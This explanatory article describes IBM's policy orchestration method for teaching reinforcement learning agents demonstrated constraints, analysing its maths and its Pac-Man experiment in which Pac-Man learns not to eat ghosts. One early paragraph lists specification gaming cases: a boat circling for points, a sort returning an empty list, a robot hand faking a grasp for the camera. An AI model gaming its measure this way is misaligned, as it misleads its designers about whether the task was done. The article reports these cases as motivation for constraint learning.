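# Policy orchestration: IBM's method for teaching reinforcement learning agents ethical constraints

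## Machine ethics by example before 2018, and the tools the method uses

Policy orchestration is a method for training a software agent to pursue a goal while keeping within limits that nobody has written down. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues proposed it in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). Eight of the nine authors worked at IBM Research, and the first, Ritesh Noothigattu, worked at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agent learns two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state of its surroundings. It learns the reward policy (πR) from the task's reward alone and the constraint policy (πC) from examples of acceptable behaviour. At every step, an orchestrator picks one of the two. The authors presented the method as machine ethics and tried it on the video game Pac-Man, where the unwritten limit was that Pac-Man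 should not eat ghosts.

### Ethics as a constraint on a goal

The authors define machine ethics broadly, as "adding ethics and/or constraints to a particular system's decision making process". Their abstract lists business process guidelines alongside laws and moral values, so a film recommender that follows a parent's list of forbidden genres would qualify, whatever the parent's reasons.

In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) expected engineers to treat ethics as one more set of constraints on a working program, no different in kind from the others. Designers would still have to decide how specific to make each constraint ("Obey posted speed limits" or "Never cause harm to a human being") and whether to make it hard, so that it always holds, or soft, so that it may give way to another goal. The result would be what they called "bounded morality", in which a machine behaves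 inoffensively as long as the situations it meets fit the constraints its designers predicted. They put off the question of whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent and asked only how to make it act like one. The IBM constraint is soft, because the user sets a trade-off weight (λ) that determines how much it counts against the game's points.

The IBM team worried that an agent might reach its goal in a way people find unacceptable, a problem researchers call specification gaming. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018), a position paper by two members of the team, lists cases from a collection made at DeepMind. An agent in a boat-racing game circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly because they gave points. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted. A robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to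 grasp the object. Each system did well by the measure its designers had chosen, but that measure left something out. A designer who sees the boat circling can add a penalty for it, but only after the fact. The team wanted a way to supply what was missing without having to list it.

### Principles or examples

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) named two broad approaches to giving machines ethics. A top-down approach gives the machine explicit principles or rules, while a bottom-up approach teaches it right and wrong by examples. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey that classified 48 systems, still used this scheme and described the risks of each approach. Rules make behaviour predictable, but people seldom hold their moral knowledge in a form detailed enough to program, and some of it is lost or distorted when it is turned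 into rules. Learning from examples avoids this problem but requires consistently labelled data, and the system may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training. The two approaches can be combined, which Allen, Smit and Wallach thought necessary where neither covers everything a machine needs.

The choice also tends to depend on the technology. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) observed shortly before the IBM work that learning methods suit the bottom-up approach and symbolic, logic-based methods suit the top-down one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) points out that top-down systems are easier to check, because programmers have long experience in verifying symbolic reasoning. It adds that the same techniques work on a learned system if it learns an explicit set of rules.

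The IBM team chose the bottom-up route because they were interested in cases where only examples are available. For example, a parent can say whether a child may watch a particular film, but may be unable to state the rule behind the answer.

### Reinforcement learning

The task itself the agent learns by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in Pac-Man, where everything in the maze is), a set of actions (the moves open to the player), probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, normally just below 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, and the agent's aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

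r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. A policy's value function gives the discounted sum of rewards an agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows that policy. It therefore shows whether a state is good, even when the step that led there earned nothing.

Q-learning is a common way to find a good policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted sum of rewards to expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew all the Q-values could take the action with the highest one. Most games have too many states to store every Q-value in a table, so Noothigattu and colleagues approximate Q(s, a) as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest food. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward r it has just received plus γ times the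 highest estimated Q-value in the new state. It then adjusts each weight slightly to shrink the difference, in proportion to that feature's value. During training it also takes a random action with some small probability, because otherwise it might never discover that an untried action is better.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

All this assumes that somebody has written the reward function, which for many tasks is the hard part. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could write down the weights, although they could drive competently. Demonstrating the task is easier, and inverse reinforcement learning infers from the recorded behaviour the reward that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing.

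The record by itself cannot settle the answer. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and that set always has unhelpful members: if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng got round this by asking for less. They assumed that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of known features:

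R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ measures something about the state, such as whether the car has just hit another, and each w is a weight for how good or bad that is. The list μ contains the discounted total of each feature that a policy produces on average. The policy's expected reward is w · μ, the sum of each total times its weight. Two policies with nearly the same feature totals therefore earn nearly the same reward, whatever the true weights are, provided their overall size has a limit. A learner can thus earn nearly the same reward as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants, by matching the demonstrator's totals, estimated as an average over the recorded runs.

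The algorithm works in rounds, starting with an arbitrary policy and computing its totals. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. For example, if the demonstrator never crashes and the candidates often do, crashing will get a negative weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning on those weights produces a new policy. The algorithm adds this policy to its collection and searches for weights again, stopping when the widest margin falls below a chosen tolerance. By then, at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the demonstrator, as measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or mix them at random in the proportions that come closest to the demonstrator's totals.

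Two limits carry over to the IBM method. First, Abbeel and Ng guarantee the learner's behaviour, but they say that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This is enough for imitation, but the IBM team also uses the inferred weights as the learned constraint reward that helps to train the orchestrator, where a wrong weight could do harm that it would not do in imitation alone. Second, a person has to supply the list of features. If the demonstrator cares about something that no feature registers, the learner may perform worse than the demonstrator, by an amount that depends on how much of the true reward the features miss.

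### Bandits and Thompson sampling

The method also needs a way to choose between policies, which the IBM team took from the theory of bandits. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player faces several machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs, pulls one at a time, and sees only that arm's payoff. In a contextual bandit, the player first gets a list of numbers describing the situation, called the context, and has to learn which arm has the best expected payoff in each situation. A common assumption is again linear, that an arm's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context, with hidden weights specific to that arm. The usual measure of performance is regret, the total amount by which the player's payoffs fall short of what the best choices would have earned.

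*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty as balancing the use of what one knows against learning more. For each arm, Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the hidden weights, centred on a fit to the rewards so far and wide where data are scarce. In every round it draws one random guess per arm from these distributions, computes the reward each arm would give in the present context if its guess were true, and plays the arm with the highest result. It then observes the actual reward and updates that arm's distribution. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it occasionally produces a high guess and gets another trial, while an arm with a long poor record rarely does. The technique is still in use, and *Ballad* (2026) applies it to choosing between language models.

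In a standard bandit, unlike in a Markov decision process, pulling an arm does not change the situation the player faces next. Every move in Pac-Man affects what comes next, so the IBM team had to alter the payoff to account for this.

### IBM's earlier bandits

Before the orchestrator, IBM had built an agent that learned constraints from examples in the simpler bandit setting. *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes this agent, and three of the paper's four authors also worked on policy orchestration. During a teaching phase, the agent makes choices and a teacher marks each as allowed or not. After that, its only feedback is reward. It scores each option with a weighted sum of the estimated reward and the teacher's estimated approval. The system's designer sets the weight σ between 0 (only the constraints count)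 and 1 (only the reward counts).

The main test was film recommendation with parental guidance. It used the 100 most active users and 1,000 most-rated films from the MovieLens collection, random ages assigned to the users in line with US census figures, and a table of the genres off limits to each age band. The agent received only verdicts derived from the table, not the table itself. After 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples, an agent that optimised only for reward broke the constraints about 27,650 times in 50,000 recommendations. With σ at 0.5 it broke them 212 times, and with σ at 0.25 not at all.

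Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the learner with an agent that was given the constraints directly as a filter. At σ = 0.25, the learner came out slightly ahead on reward, with an average regret of 0.222 against 0.229. This lead means little, because the filter agent's regret varied between 0.215 and 0.229 across batches of runs, even though it doesn't use the teaching examples. It is safer to conclude that the learner did as well as an agent that knew the rules. More surprisingly, random choices in the teaching phase taught the constraints better than Thompson sampling did. With the same 100,000 examples and σ at 0.25, the agent taught by Thompson sampling still committed about 540 violations. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but Thompson sampling may try too few of the options the teacher forbids, because it soon settles on ones the teacher approves.

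The second test used patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose is hard to find. The agent earned reward for choosing correctly among low, medium and high doses. The researchers then invented two patient characteristics, assigned them at random, and ruled that a patient with both should get no warfarin, on grounds of quality of life. Obeying this rule always reduced reward, and the results were weaker than in the first test. At σ = 0.25, the agent matched the filter agent's regret while making about 75 errors per 1,000 decisions. In both tests, the researchers wrote the rule and generated the examples from it, rather than having parents or doctors teach the agent. This makes violations easy to count, but the tests don't show how the agent would handle the less consistent judgments of real people.

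Two earlier systems also came close to the orchestrator. Noothigattu and colleagues credit Wu and Lin (2017) with a system that uses inverse reinforcement learning to align an agent with ethical guidelines, assuming that most of its examples follow those guidelines. That system keeps a single policy, so an observer cannot tell which consideration led to a given move. Laroche and Feraud's (2017) algorithm selects among several learned policies, but it chooses one for a whole episode, regardless of the state.

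### From "interpretable" to "ethical values"

Rossi and Mattei put these pieces into a programme, describing two IBM projects as prototypes of the top-down and bottom-up approaches. The top-down prototype writes a person's preferences and the ethical priorities in the same logical notation and measures the distance between them. If the distance is small, the system follows the person's preferences; if it is too large, the system works down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. The bottom-up prototype is the constrained bandit, and they mention the orchestrator as its extension to tasks with many steps. They leave open how to combine written rules with learned behaviour and who should decide the ethical boundary. The paper won a Blue Sky Idea award at the 2019 AAAI conference. In its January 2019 statement *Building ethically aligned AI*, IBM Research described the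 work as part of a long-term effort with MIT to embed ethical principles in AI systems.

Policy orchestration appeared in three versions. The preprint of September 2018 had "interpretable" in its title. A full article followed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 2019, renamed *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. In August 2019 the IJCAI conference published a five-page version with the same title (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), which a footnote identifies as an extended abstract of the journal article. The wording used for the constrained bandit changed similarly. *Online learning with Corrupted context* (2020) cites both the conference paper on "behavioral constraints" and a 2019 article by the same four authors, in the same IBM journal, on learning "ethical priorities".

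The new title reflects a change in emphasis more than in content. The preprint already contained the passage on machine ethics, almost word for word. It also had a paragraph on transparency, meaning that people can see why a system made its choices, and listed interpretability as one of four reasons for using an orchestrator. The conference version drops that paragraph and keeps only the other three reasons, though it still calls interpretability an important property of the method. The Pac-Man experiment and its scores are identical in both versions.

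## How the method works: two policies and a bandit that chooses between them

Noothigattu and colleagues describe the problem as a Markov decision process with several objectives. Each step produces one reward per objective, and the agent can observe all but one of these rewards. For the hidden objective, it has only recorded sequences of the demonstrators' states and actions. In Pac-Man, the agent can observe the game's points but not the reward the demonstrators are pursuing when they avoid eating the ghosts.

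The formal aim is to maximise the discounted sum of each reward on the list. No policy can maximise all of them when the objectives conflict, so in this method the user decides how much each one counts by setting λ.

### Training the two policies

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm first infers the learned constraint reward from the demonstrations. The agent then practises with this reward in place of the game's points to learn πC. Separately, it plays the unmodified game and learns πR from the points. Both policies are finished before the orchestrator starts to learn.

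The name "constraint reward" is a little misleading, because inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward for everything the demonstrators do, and a demonstrator who avoids eating ghosts is also trying to clear the maze. In the Pac-Man test, the learned reward had positive weights for eating dots and for winning, as well as a large penalty for eating ghosts. So πC imitates the demonstrators' whole way of playing and can play the game on its own.

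Demonstrations also don't determine the scale of the learned reward, because multiplying all its weights by ten leaves the same behaviour optimal. The team therefore scaled the weights so that the sum of their absolute values roughly matched that of the game's own reward weights.

### The orchestrator's loop

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit with two arms, πC and πR. Its context c is a short list of features of the current state. For each arm k, it keeps a matrix Bₖ, which starts as the identity matrix, and a list fₖ, which starts as zeros. From these it computes μ̂ₖ, its current estimate of the arm's hidden weights. Each training step then runs as follows:

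1. Compute the context c from the current state s.
2. For each arm, draw a random set of weights μ̃ₖ from a normal distribution centred on μ̂ₖ, with covariance v²Bₖ⁻¹, where v is a constant that controls how much the orchestrator explores.
3. Pick the arm with the highest predicted payoff, c · μ̃ₖ.
4. Take the action that the chosen policy prescribes in s.
5. Observe the game's reward rR, the learned constraint reward rC and the next state s′.
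6. Combine these into a single payoff r.
7. For the chosen arm only, add ccᵀ to Bₖ, add r times c to fₖ, and set μ̂ₖ to Bₖ⁻¹fₖ.

The last step fits the arm's past payoffs to the contexts in which they occurred by least squares, with the identity matrix pulling the coefficients slightly towards zero. The whole procedure is ordinary Thompson sampling except for the arms and the payoff. Each arm here stands for a policy that may prescribe a different action at every step, instead of the usual single action.

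### The payoff and the trade-off weight

The payoff in step 6 is

r = λ(rC + γVC(s′)) + (1 − λ)(rR + γVR(s′))

rC and rR are the immediate rewards for the move. VC(s′) is the discounted total of learned constraint reward the agent can expect from the next state onward if it follows πC. VR(s′) is the corresponding total of game points under πR, and γ is the discount factor.

Without the two V terms, the orchestrator would evaluate a policy only by the immediate result of its next move. In Pac-Man, a capsule that makes the ghosts edible earns no points in itself, and every step towards it loses a point, so immediate reward alone would count against fetching it. VR(s′) credits the move with the points that may follow, and VC(s′) lowers the payoff of a move into a position where even πC would have difficulty avoiding a violation.

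Each bracket, averaged over the possible next states, is a Q-value, so the payoff is a weighted sum of two Q-values for the same action. At λ = 0 only the game's points count, and the orchestrator should always play πR, because πR already picks the action with the highest Q-value for points and πC can at best tie with it. At λ = 1 it should always play πC, for the same reason. In between, it should play whichever policy's action has the higher weighted sum.

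The number has no fixed meaning, because it depends on how the two rewards are scaled. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) demonstrates this with agents facing the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley harms one person instead of several. One ethical theory counted the people harmed, while another penalised the act of diverting. Setting that penalty at 1 or at 10 made no difference to the second theory's preferences, but it changed the behaviour of an agent that maximised the weighted sum. Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative divides each theory's values by how widely they typically vary, so that rescaling has no effect.

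The IBM scaling is a simpler convention, and a λ of 0.3 does not give the constraint 30% of the influence in any useful sense. A user can still try several values and watch what the agent does, which is easy in a game but harder where a violation does real damage. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest investigating whether the agent could learn λ from demonstrations as well.

### The case for keeping a reward policy

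πC can play the game and also respects the constraint, but the paper gives several reasons not to use it for every move. People who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at scoring, and they make mistakes, so a policy that imitates them may score poorly too. The agent may also find ways to combine the two policies that obey the constraint and score higher than any demonstrator. Finally, demonstrations can't cover every situation, because some are too dangerous to demonstrate and others too mundane to be worth demonstrating. In those situations the agent can learn by trial and error.

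The point about scoring seems the strongest. The argument from missing demonstrations is limited, because where demonstrations are missing, the learned constraint reward is still the agent's only guide to what is acceptable. If the reward's features do not capture a violation there, neither πC nor the payoff will account for it.

In any state, the agent can take only an action that one of its two policies proposes, so it can't find a compromise that neither of them proposes. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that shares two authors with the IBM work, gives an example with three actions. A policy for the goal gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and a policy for the constraints gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to choose the middle action as a compromise. If each policy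 proposes only its most probable action, an orchestrator of the IBM kind can never choose the middle one. Averaging the probabilities doesn't make it the top choice either, because it gets exactly 1/3 whatever the weights, and one of the other two always gets at least as much.

Glazier and colleagues instead used a psychological model of choice, in which attention jumps at random between the goal and the constraints while preferences build up. This can make the middle action the most likely. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, their agent took shorter paths and violated fewer constraints than one that averaged the probabilities. They did not test a learned orchestrator like IBM's, so their results don't show which approach would do better.

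### Merging the objectives earlier

The preprint describes two alternatives that produce a single policy. In the first, the designer adds the learned constraint reward to the game's reward and trains one policy on the sum. In the second, the designer records πR playing many games, adds the recordings to the constrained demonstrations, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward from all the data. Either design could use a weight like λ.

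Merging the rewards into a weighted sum has a theoretical advantage. A policy that is optimal for that sum scores at least as high on it as any other policy, including one that switches between πC and πR, so if training goes perfectly, the orchestrator can match this design on the weighted sum but never beat it. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) later used a related approach in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They first formalise the moral values, then design an environment in which the agent learns to behave ethically while pursuing its own objective.

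Training rarely goes perfectly, however, and separate values can be easier to learn. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on 1,000 example states from a fruit-collecting task on a 5 × 5 grid. The networks learned a sum of separate values for each fruit more easily than the value of the best overall route, even though the route value would lead to better play if learned exactly. The IBM authors do not use this argument, but it supports their design. The design also lets a user who changes λ keep both policies and retrain only the orchestrator.

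Merging the data looks weaker because an algorithm that matches average behaviour would blend the two goals. If half the recordings show an agent hunting ghosts and half show one avoiding them, it will aim for about half as much hunting as in the first group. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, by Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, shows that such algorithms can learn from several teachers whose rewards are random variations on one underlying reward. A policy that maximises points and a demonstrator who avoids ghosts don't meet that condition, since they differ on whether to hunt ghosts, which is what the agent is supposed to learn.

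The researchers chose to combine policies for interpretability. An observer can see which policy is acting at each step and, because the orchestrator is a linear model of a few features, what in the state led to that choice. The preprint doesn't test the three designs against each other, the conference version leaves out the alternatives, and the journal article's abstract mentions no comparison. The case for this design therefore rests on interpretability, without evidence that it performs better than the other two.

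### Values that assume no switching

A more serious problem is that the payoff adds two values that rest on incompatible assumptions. VC(s′) assumes that πC will choose every later action, while VR(s′) assumes that πR will. The orchestrator may switch policies at the next step, so neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

Researchers knew of this flaw in related systems well before 2018. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) studied an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward. A central arbitrator adds up their Q-values and takes the action with the highest sum. The agent behaves suboptimally if each learner uses Q-learning, which assumes that the learner's own highest-valued action will come next. It reaches the best overall policy if each learner instead uses Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

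Laroche and colleagues traced the problem to adding up each learner's best case. The total is at least as high as the best that any single course of action can achieve, and it is higher where the learners' best actions differ. Suppose an agent can reach one of two goals, each worth 1, and reaching either ends the task. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, going to a goal scores 1. Waiting a turn scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each learner's score assumes the agent will go to that learner's goal next, so the agent waits forever.

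The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with fruit, two randomly moving ghosts and a separate learner for each possible fruit position. With γ at 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 gave near-optimal play because distant rewards then counted for little, but it also made the player more vulnerable to noise in the rewards.

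None of this work tested the IBM orchestrator, and the problem of endless waiting does not directly apply to it, because it can wait only if one of its policies proposes waiting. A more applicable problem comes from a dilemma that Ecoffet and Lehman used, in which an agent can save several people by pushing a large man in front of a trolley but must first lie to a guard who protects him. Agents trained with Q-learning often lied and then did not push him, which satisfied neither of the two ethical theories involved.

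The IBM payoff can produce the same result. Suppose that saving the people earns 10 points of task reward, that the learned constraint reward is −1 for the lie and −20 for the push, and that λ is 0.5 with no discounting. When the agent considers lying, VR(s′) is 10, because πR would go on to push, and VC(s′) is 0, because πC would not. The payoff for lying is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, against 0 for doing nothing, so the agent lies. At the next step, the payoff for pushing is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, so the agent stops. The lie achieves nothing, even though the orchestrator chose the option with the higher payoff both times. The equivalent in Pac-Man would be fetching a capsule in order to eat ghosts and then not eating them.

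The problem disappears at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where a single policy chooses every action, and it should be small where the two policies mostly agree. A more general fix would replace VC and VR with two values of the orchestrator's own behaviour, one measured in learned constraint reward and the other in points. Laroche and colleagues tried the equivalent in Pac-Boy and got near-optimal play with γ at 0.9. They proved that their version reaches the best overall policy if every learner observes the full state. That guarantee would not apply to an orchestrator that observes only a few features.

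Bandit theory doesn't fill this gap. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) proved that total regret very probably grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Unlike the standard bandit model, their proof covers cases where a player's choices affect later contexts, even if an adversary picks each context after seeing all earlier choices and rewards.

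The proof requires the expected payoff to be a fixed linear function of the context. The orchestrator's payoff depends on the whole state of the maze, but its context in the Pac-Man test contained only a constant and one distance. Many states share the same context, and how often each occurs changes as the orchestrator learns, so the expected payoff for a given context can change too. Regret also compares each choice only with the best arm in the context that came up, so it doesn't count the harm of leading the agent into a worse situation. The V terms are meant to account for that harm, but they do so correctly only if the orchestrator doesn't switch policies.

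## The Pac-Man experiment: what the agent learned and whether it counts as ethics

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on a single maze, in the version of Pac-Man that Berkeley's AI course uses. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each dot it eats and 500 for clearing the maze. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it, which also ends the game. Eating either of two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames. Scared ghosts move at half speed, and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and is dangerous again.

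The maze has 97 dots, and clearing it takes more than 100 steps, so a player who eats no ghosts can score at most 970 + 500 − 100 = 1,370. Eating two ghosts twice each, once per capsule, adds 800 points and raises the maximum to 2,170. A perfect player who obeys the constraint therefore gives up over a third of the points, so the agent has an incentive to break it.

### Demonstrations from a program

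Another program generated the 100 demonstrations. The researchers trained it on the game's points plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, so each ghost it ate lowered its total by 800 points. To imitate human error, they made it move at random 3% of the time, or three or four moves in a game of just over 100 steps. Fudzilla's *IBM turns Pac Man vegan* (2018), a news item relaying a Fast Company article, reported that the data came from games humans had played, but the published experiment used synthetic data.

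The researchers say they would have preferred human demonstrations. They also point out that nobody could produce demonstrations the way they did in a real domain, because that requires knowing the constraint exactly.

Using a program instead of human demonstrators probably made the task easier. The program's random mistakes can happen anywhere in the maze and largely average out over 100 games, whereas people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult spots and may disagree about what the rule is. The program was also good at the game because it had been trained using the game's points, so the experiment didn't test πR where it should help most, when the demonstrators score poorly.

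Over 100 games, πC averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score only about 100 points more than that, so the orchestrator could improve on πC by at most 8% without eating any. πR averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best game of 2,144. Its average was 494 points below its own ceiling, so it isn't obvious that πR was the better player even when no ghosts were scared, although missed ghosts could account for much of the shortfall. The experiment could show an orchestrator learning to avoid eating ghosts, but it left little room to show that using one beats playing πC throughout.

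### What the agent inferred

The inverse reinforcement learning step used four features: the number of dots eaten in a step, whether Pac-Man won, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether Pac-Man lost. The table compares the learned weights with the game's points and the demonstrating program's reward. The last column shows the published weights multiplied by about 958, so that their absolute values add up to 1,210, as those of the game's four rewards do.

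| Event | Game's points | Demonstrating program's reward | Learned weight (÷ 1,000) | Learned weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +10 | +2.84 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +500 | +55.07 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −800 | −970.59 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −500 | −234.34 | −225 |

The agent clearly learned that the demonstrator avoids eating ghosts. But one of the four features already counted ghosts eaten, so the agent only had to find the sign and size of that feature's weight. Without that feature, no combination of the other three weights could have expressed the constraint. A designer who can name the forbidden act as a feature already knows most of what the demonstrations are supposed to teach. It is harder to learn a constraint when the demonstrators avoid something the designer hasn't thought to measure.

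The proportions are also off. In the demonstrating program's reward, eating a ghost was 1.6 times as bad as losing, while in the learned reward it is about four times as bad. The same problem appeared when the researchers tested the inference on 100 games played by πR, where the right answer was the game's own reward. The inferred weights were 2.44 for dots, 138.80 for winning, 282.49 for ghosts and −949.17 for losing (again divided by 1,000). This makes a ghost worth about two wins, although in the game a win is worth two and a half ghosts. The researchers note that the two rewards lead to almost the same optimal play, but the size of each weight still matters when the orchestrator adds the learned reward to the game's points.

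### Why the behaviour changes abruptly

The researchers trained the orchestrator for 100 games at each value of λ and averaged its results over 100 test games. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22.

The weights suggest why the change is so abrupt. Ignoring later consequences, eating a ghost changes the orchestrator's payoff by

(1 − λ) × 200 − λ × 930 = 200 − 1,130λ

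This is positive when λ is below 200/1,130, or about 0.18, and negative above it. Every ghost carries the same points and the same penalty, so the sign changes at the same λ for all of them. A user would therefore have almost no chance of getting a Pac-Man that eats ghosts only sparingly by adjusting λ. If some ghosts were worth more than others, the change would probably happen in several steps.

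The figure of 0.18 is calculated from the published weights, not reported in the paper, and is somewhat below the observed threshold. For the balance to tip between 0.215 and 0.22, a ghost would have to be worth nearly 260 points, or the learned penalty for eating it would have to be only about 720. One possible cause is that the payoff's two values assume different behaviour. While Pac-Man is still approaching a ghost, VC(s′) assumes that πC will turn away in time, so the chase loses almost no learned constraint reward until the last move. VR(s′) assumes that πR will go on to eat the ghost, so it includes the expected points from the start. This would favour πR during the chase and raise the threshold, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

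The threshold also depends on the errors in the learned weights. If the inference had recovered the demonstrating program's reward exactly, the same rescaling would have set the penalty for eating a ghost at about 535, giving a threshold of 0.27. By this calculation, an agent with λ at 0.25 would avoid eating ghosts under the weights the algorithm found but eat them under the correct ones.

### Switching between policies

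At moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to use πC whenever at least one ghost was scared and πR otherwise. A game starts with πR, switches to πC when Pac-Man eats a capsule, and returns to πR once the ghosts recover. The paper calls this intuitive, because Pac-Man can't break the constraint when no ghost is scared and is free to pursue points.

The pattern is easy to read partly because the orchestrator's context contained only a constant and the distance to the closest scared ghost. Each policy's estimated reward was therefore a straight line in that distance, and two straight lines cross at most once. Once training had settled the estimates, the orchestrator could only switch policies at a single cutoff distance or use one policy throughout. It still had to learn which policy to use on each side of the cutoff. The IBM researchers say they kept the context small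 to show this behaviour and that one could use many more features. With twenty features, an observer would still see which policy was acting, but the reason for the choice would be a sum of twenty terms.

This kind of transparency also covers only the choice of policy. According to the preprint, πR and πC may not be interpretable themselves, so an observer can see that πC has taken over but may not be able to tell why it moved Pac-Man left.

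The switching also resembles the pointless lie in the trolley example: πR can gain points by fetching a capsule and eating the scared ghosts, but as soon as it fetches one, πC takes over and avoids them. The detour may still help, since scared ghosts can't kill Pac-Man. But an agent planning to leave the ghosts alone might fetch the capsules at other times, or not at all.

### Limits and planned extensions

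Even πC ate about three ghosts in 100 games. That is good for a soft constraint but not for a rule that must never be broken, and no setting of the method guarantees zero. The test also involved only one constraint, so the agent never had to weigh one against another. Eating a ghost can be detected from a single step, whereas judging whether a promise has been kept, for example, requires knowing what happened earlier.

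Noothigattu and colleagues describe the work as only a starting point and propose extensions that address several of these simplifications. They suggest using neural networks to learn constraints without hand-made features, and developing inference methods that tolerate noisy demonstrations or need only one or two. They expect different users to demonstrate different versions of good behaviour, and suggest grouping the demonstrations by user. They also mention more sophisticated ways of mixing policies than picking one at each step.

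Removing the hand-made features would address the biggest simplification. A neural network that worked out its own features might learn constraints nobody had listed, but a person could no longer read them from the weights. The weight of −970.59 is informative because it belongs to a feature called "number of ghosts eaten".

Grouping demonstrations by user would show where people disagree, but it would not settle whom the agent should follow. Rossi and Mattei similarly note that ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time. They also ask whether human values suit machines, since machines lack feelings such as guilt and empathy that support ethical behaviour in people.

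### Is the constraint policy moral?

Nobody thinks it is wrong to eat a ghost in Pac-Man, and the researchers used it only as a stand-in for unethical behavior. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a different objection, which would apply even if the ghosts mattered morally.

They start from metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies standards of conduct in general, whether moral, legal or prudential. The same act can be right by one standard and wrong by another, so calling it "right" requires a standard. They argue that a reward function can provide one in reinforcement learning. If the ordinary reward represents the agent's self-interest, the rational policy is the one that maximises it. To call a policy moral in the same way, the designer needs a separate reward function that represents morality, which the moral policy maximises.

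In the IBM system, the game's points provide the standard of self-interest, so πR is the rational policy. The learned constraint reward ought to provide the moral standard, but it rewards eating dots and winning as well as penalising ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest, which leaves "no principled basis" for calling the agent's behaviour moral. They do credit the design with giving the agent a goal besides acting morally. (Their paper prints the weight for winning ten times too large, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

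The description of the reward is correct, and the weights determine when the mixture would matter. On the rescaled figures, eating all 97 dots and winning instead of losing is worth about 541, less than the penalty of 930 for eating one ghost. If outcomes were certain and there were no discounting, πC should therefore give up the whole game to avoid eating a single ghost, just as it would if the constraint took strict priority.

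Under uncertainty this no longer holds. Suppose dangerous ghosts corner Pac-Man early on, and its only escape is to eat a capsule, with a 30% chance of then running into a scared ghost. A reward that counted only ghosts would favour losing. The learned reward subtracts 0.3 × 930 = 279 for the risk and adds at most 541 for winning instead of losing, so πC should take the capsule. Perhaps a decent person would too. But we can't tell from the weights whether the demonstrators thought the risk morally acceptable or just wanted to win, the distinction that Knoks and Slavkovik say the system has lost.

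A designer could easily fix this for Pac-Man by setting the weights for dots, winning and losing to zero and keeping the −930, so that the reward represents only the constraint. This works only because the designer already knows which feature is the moral one.

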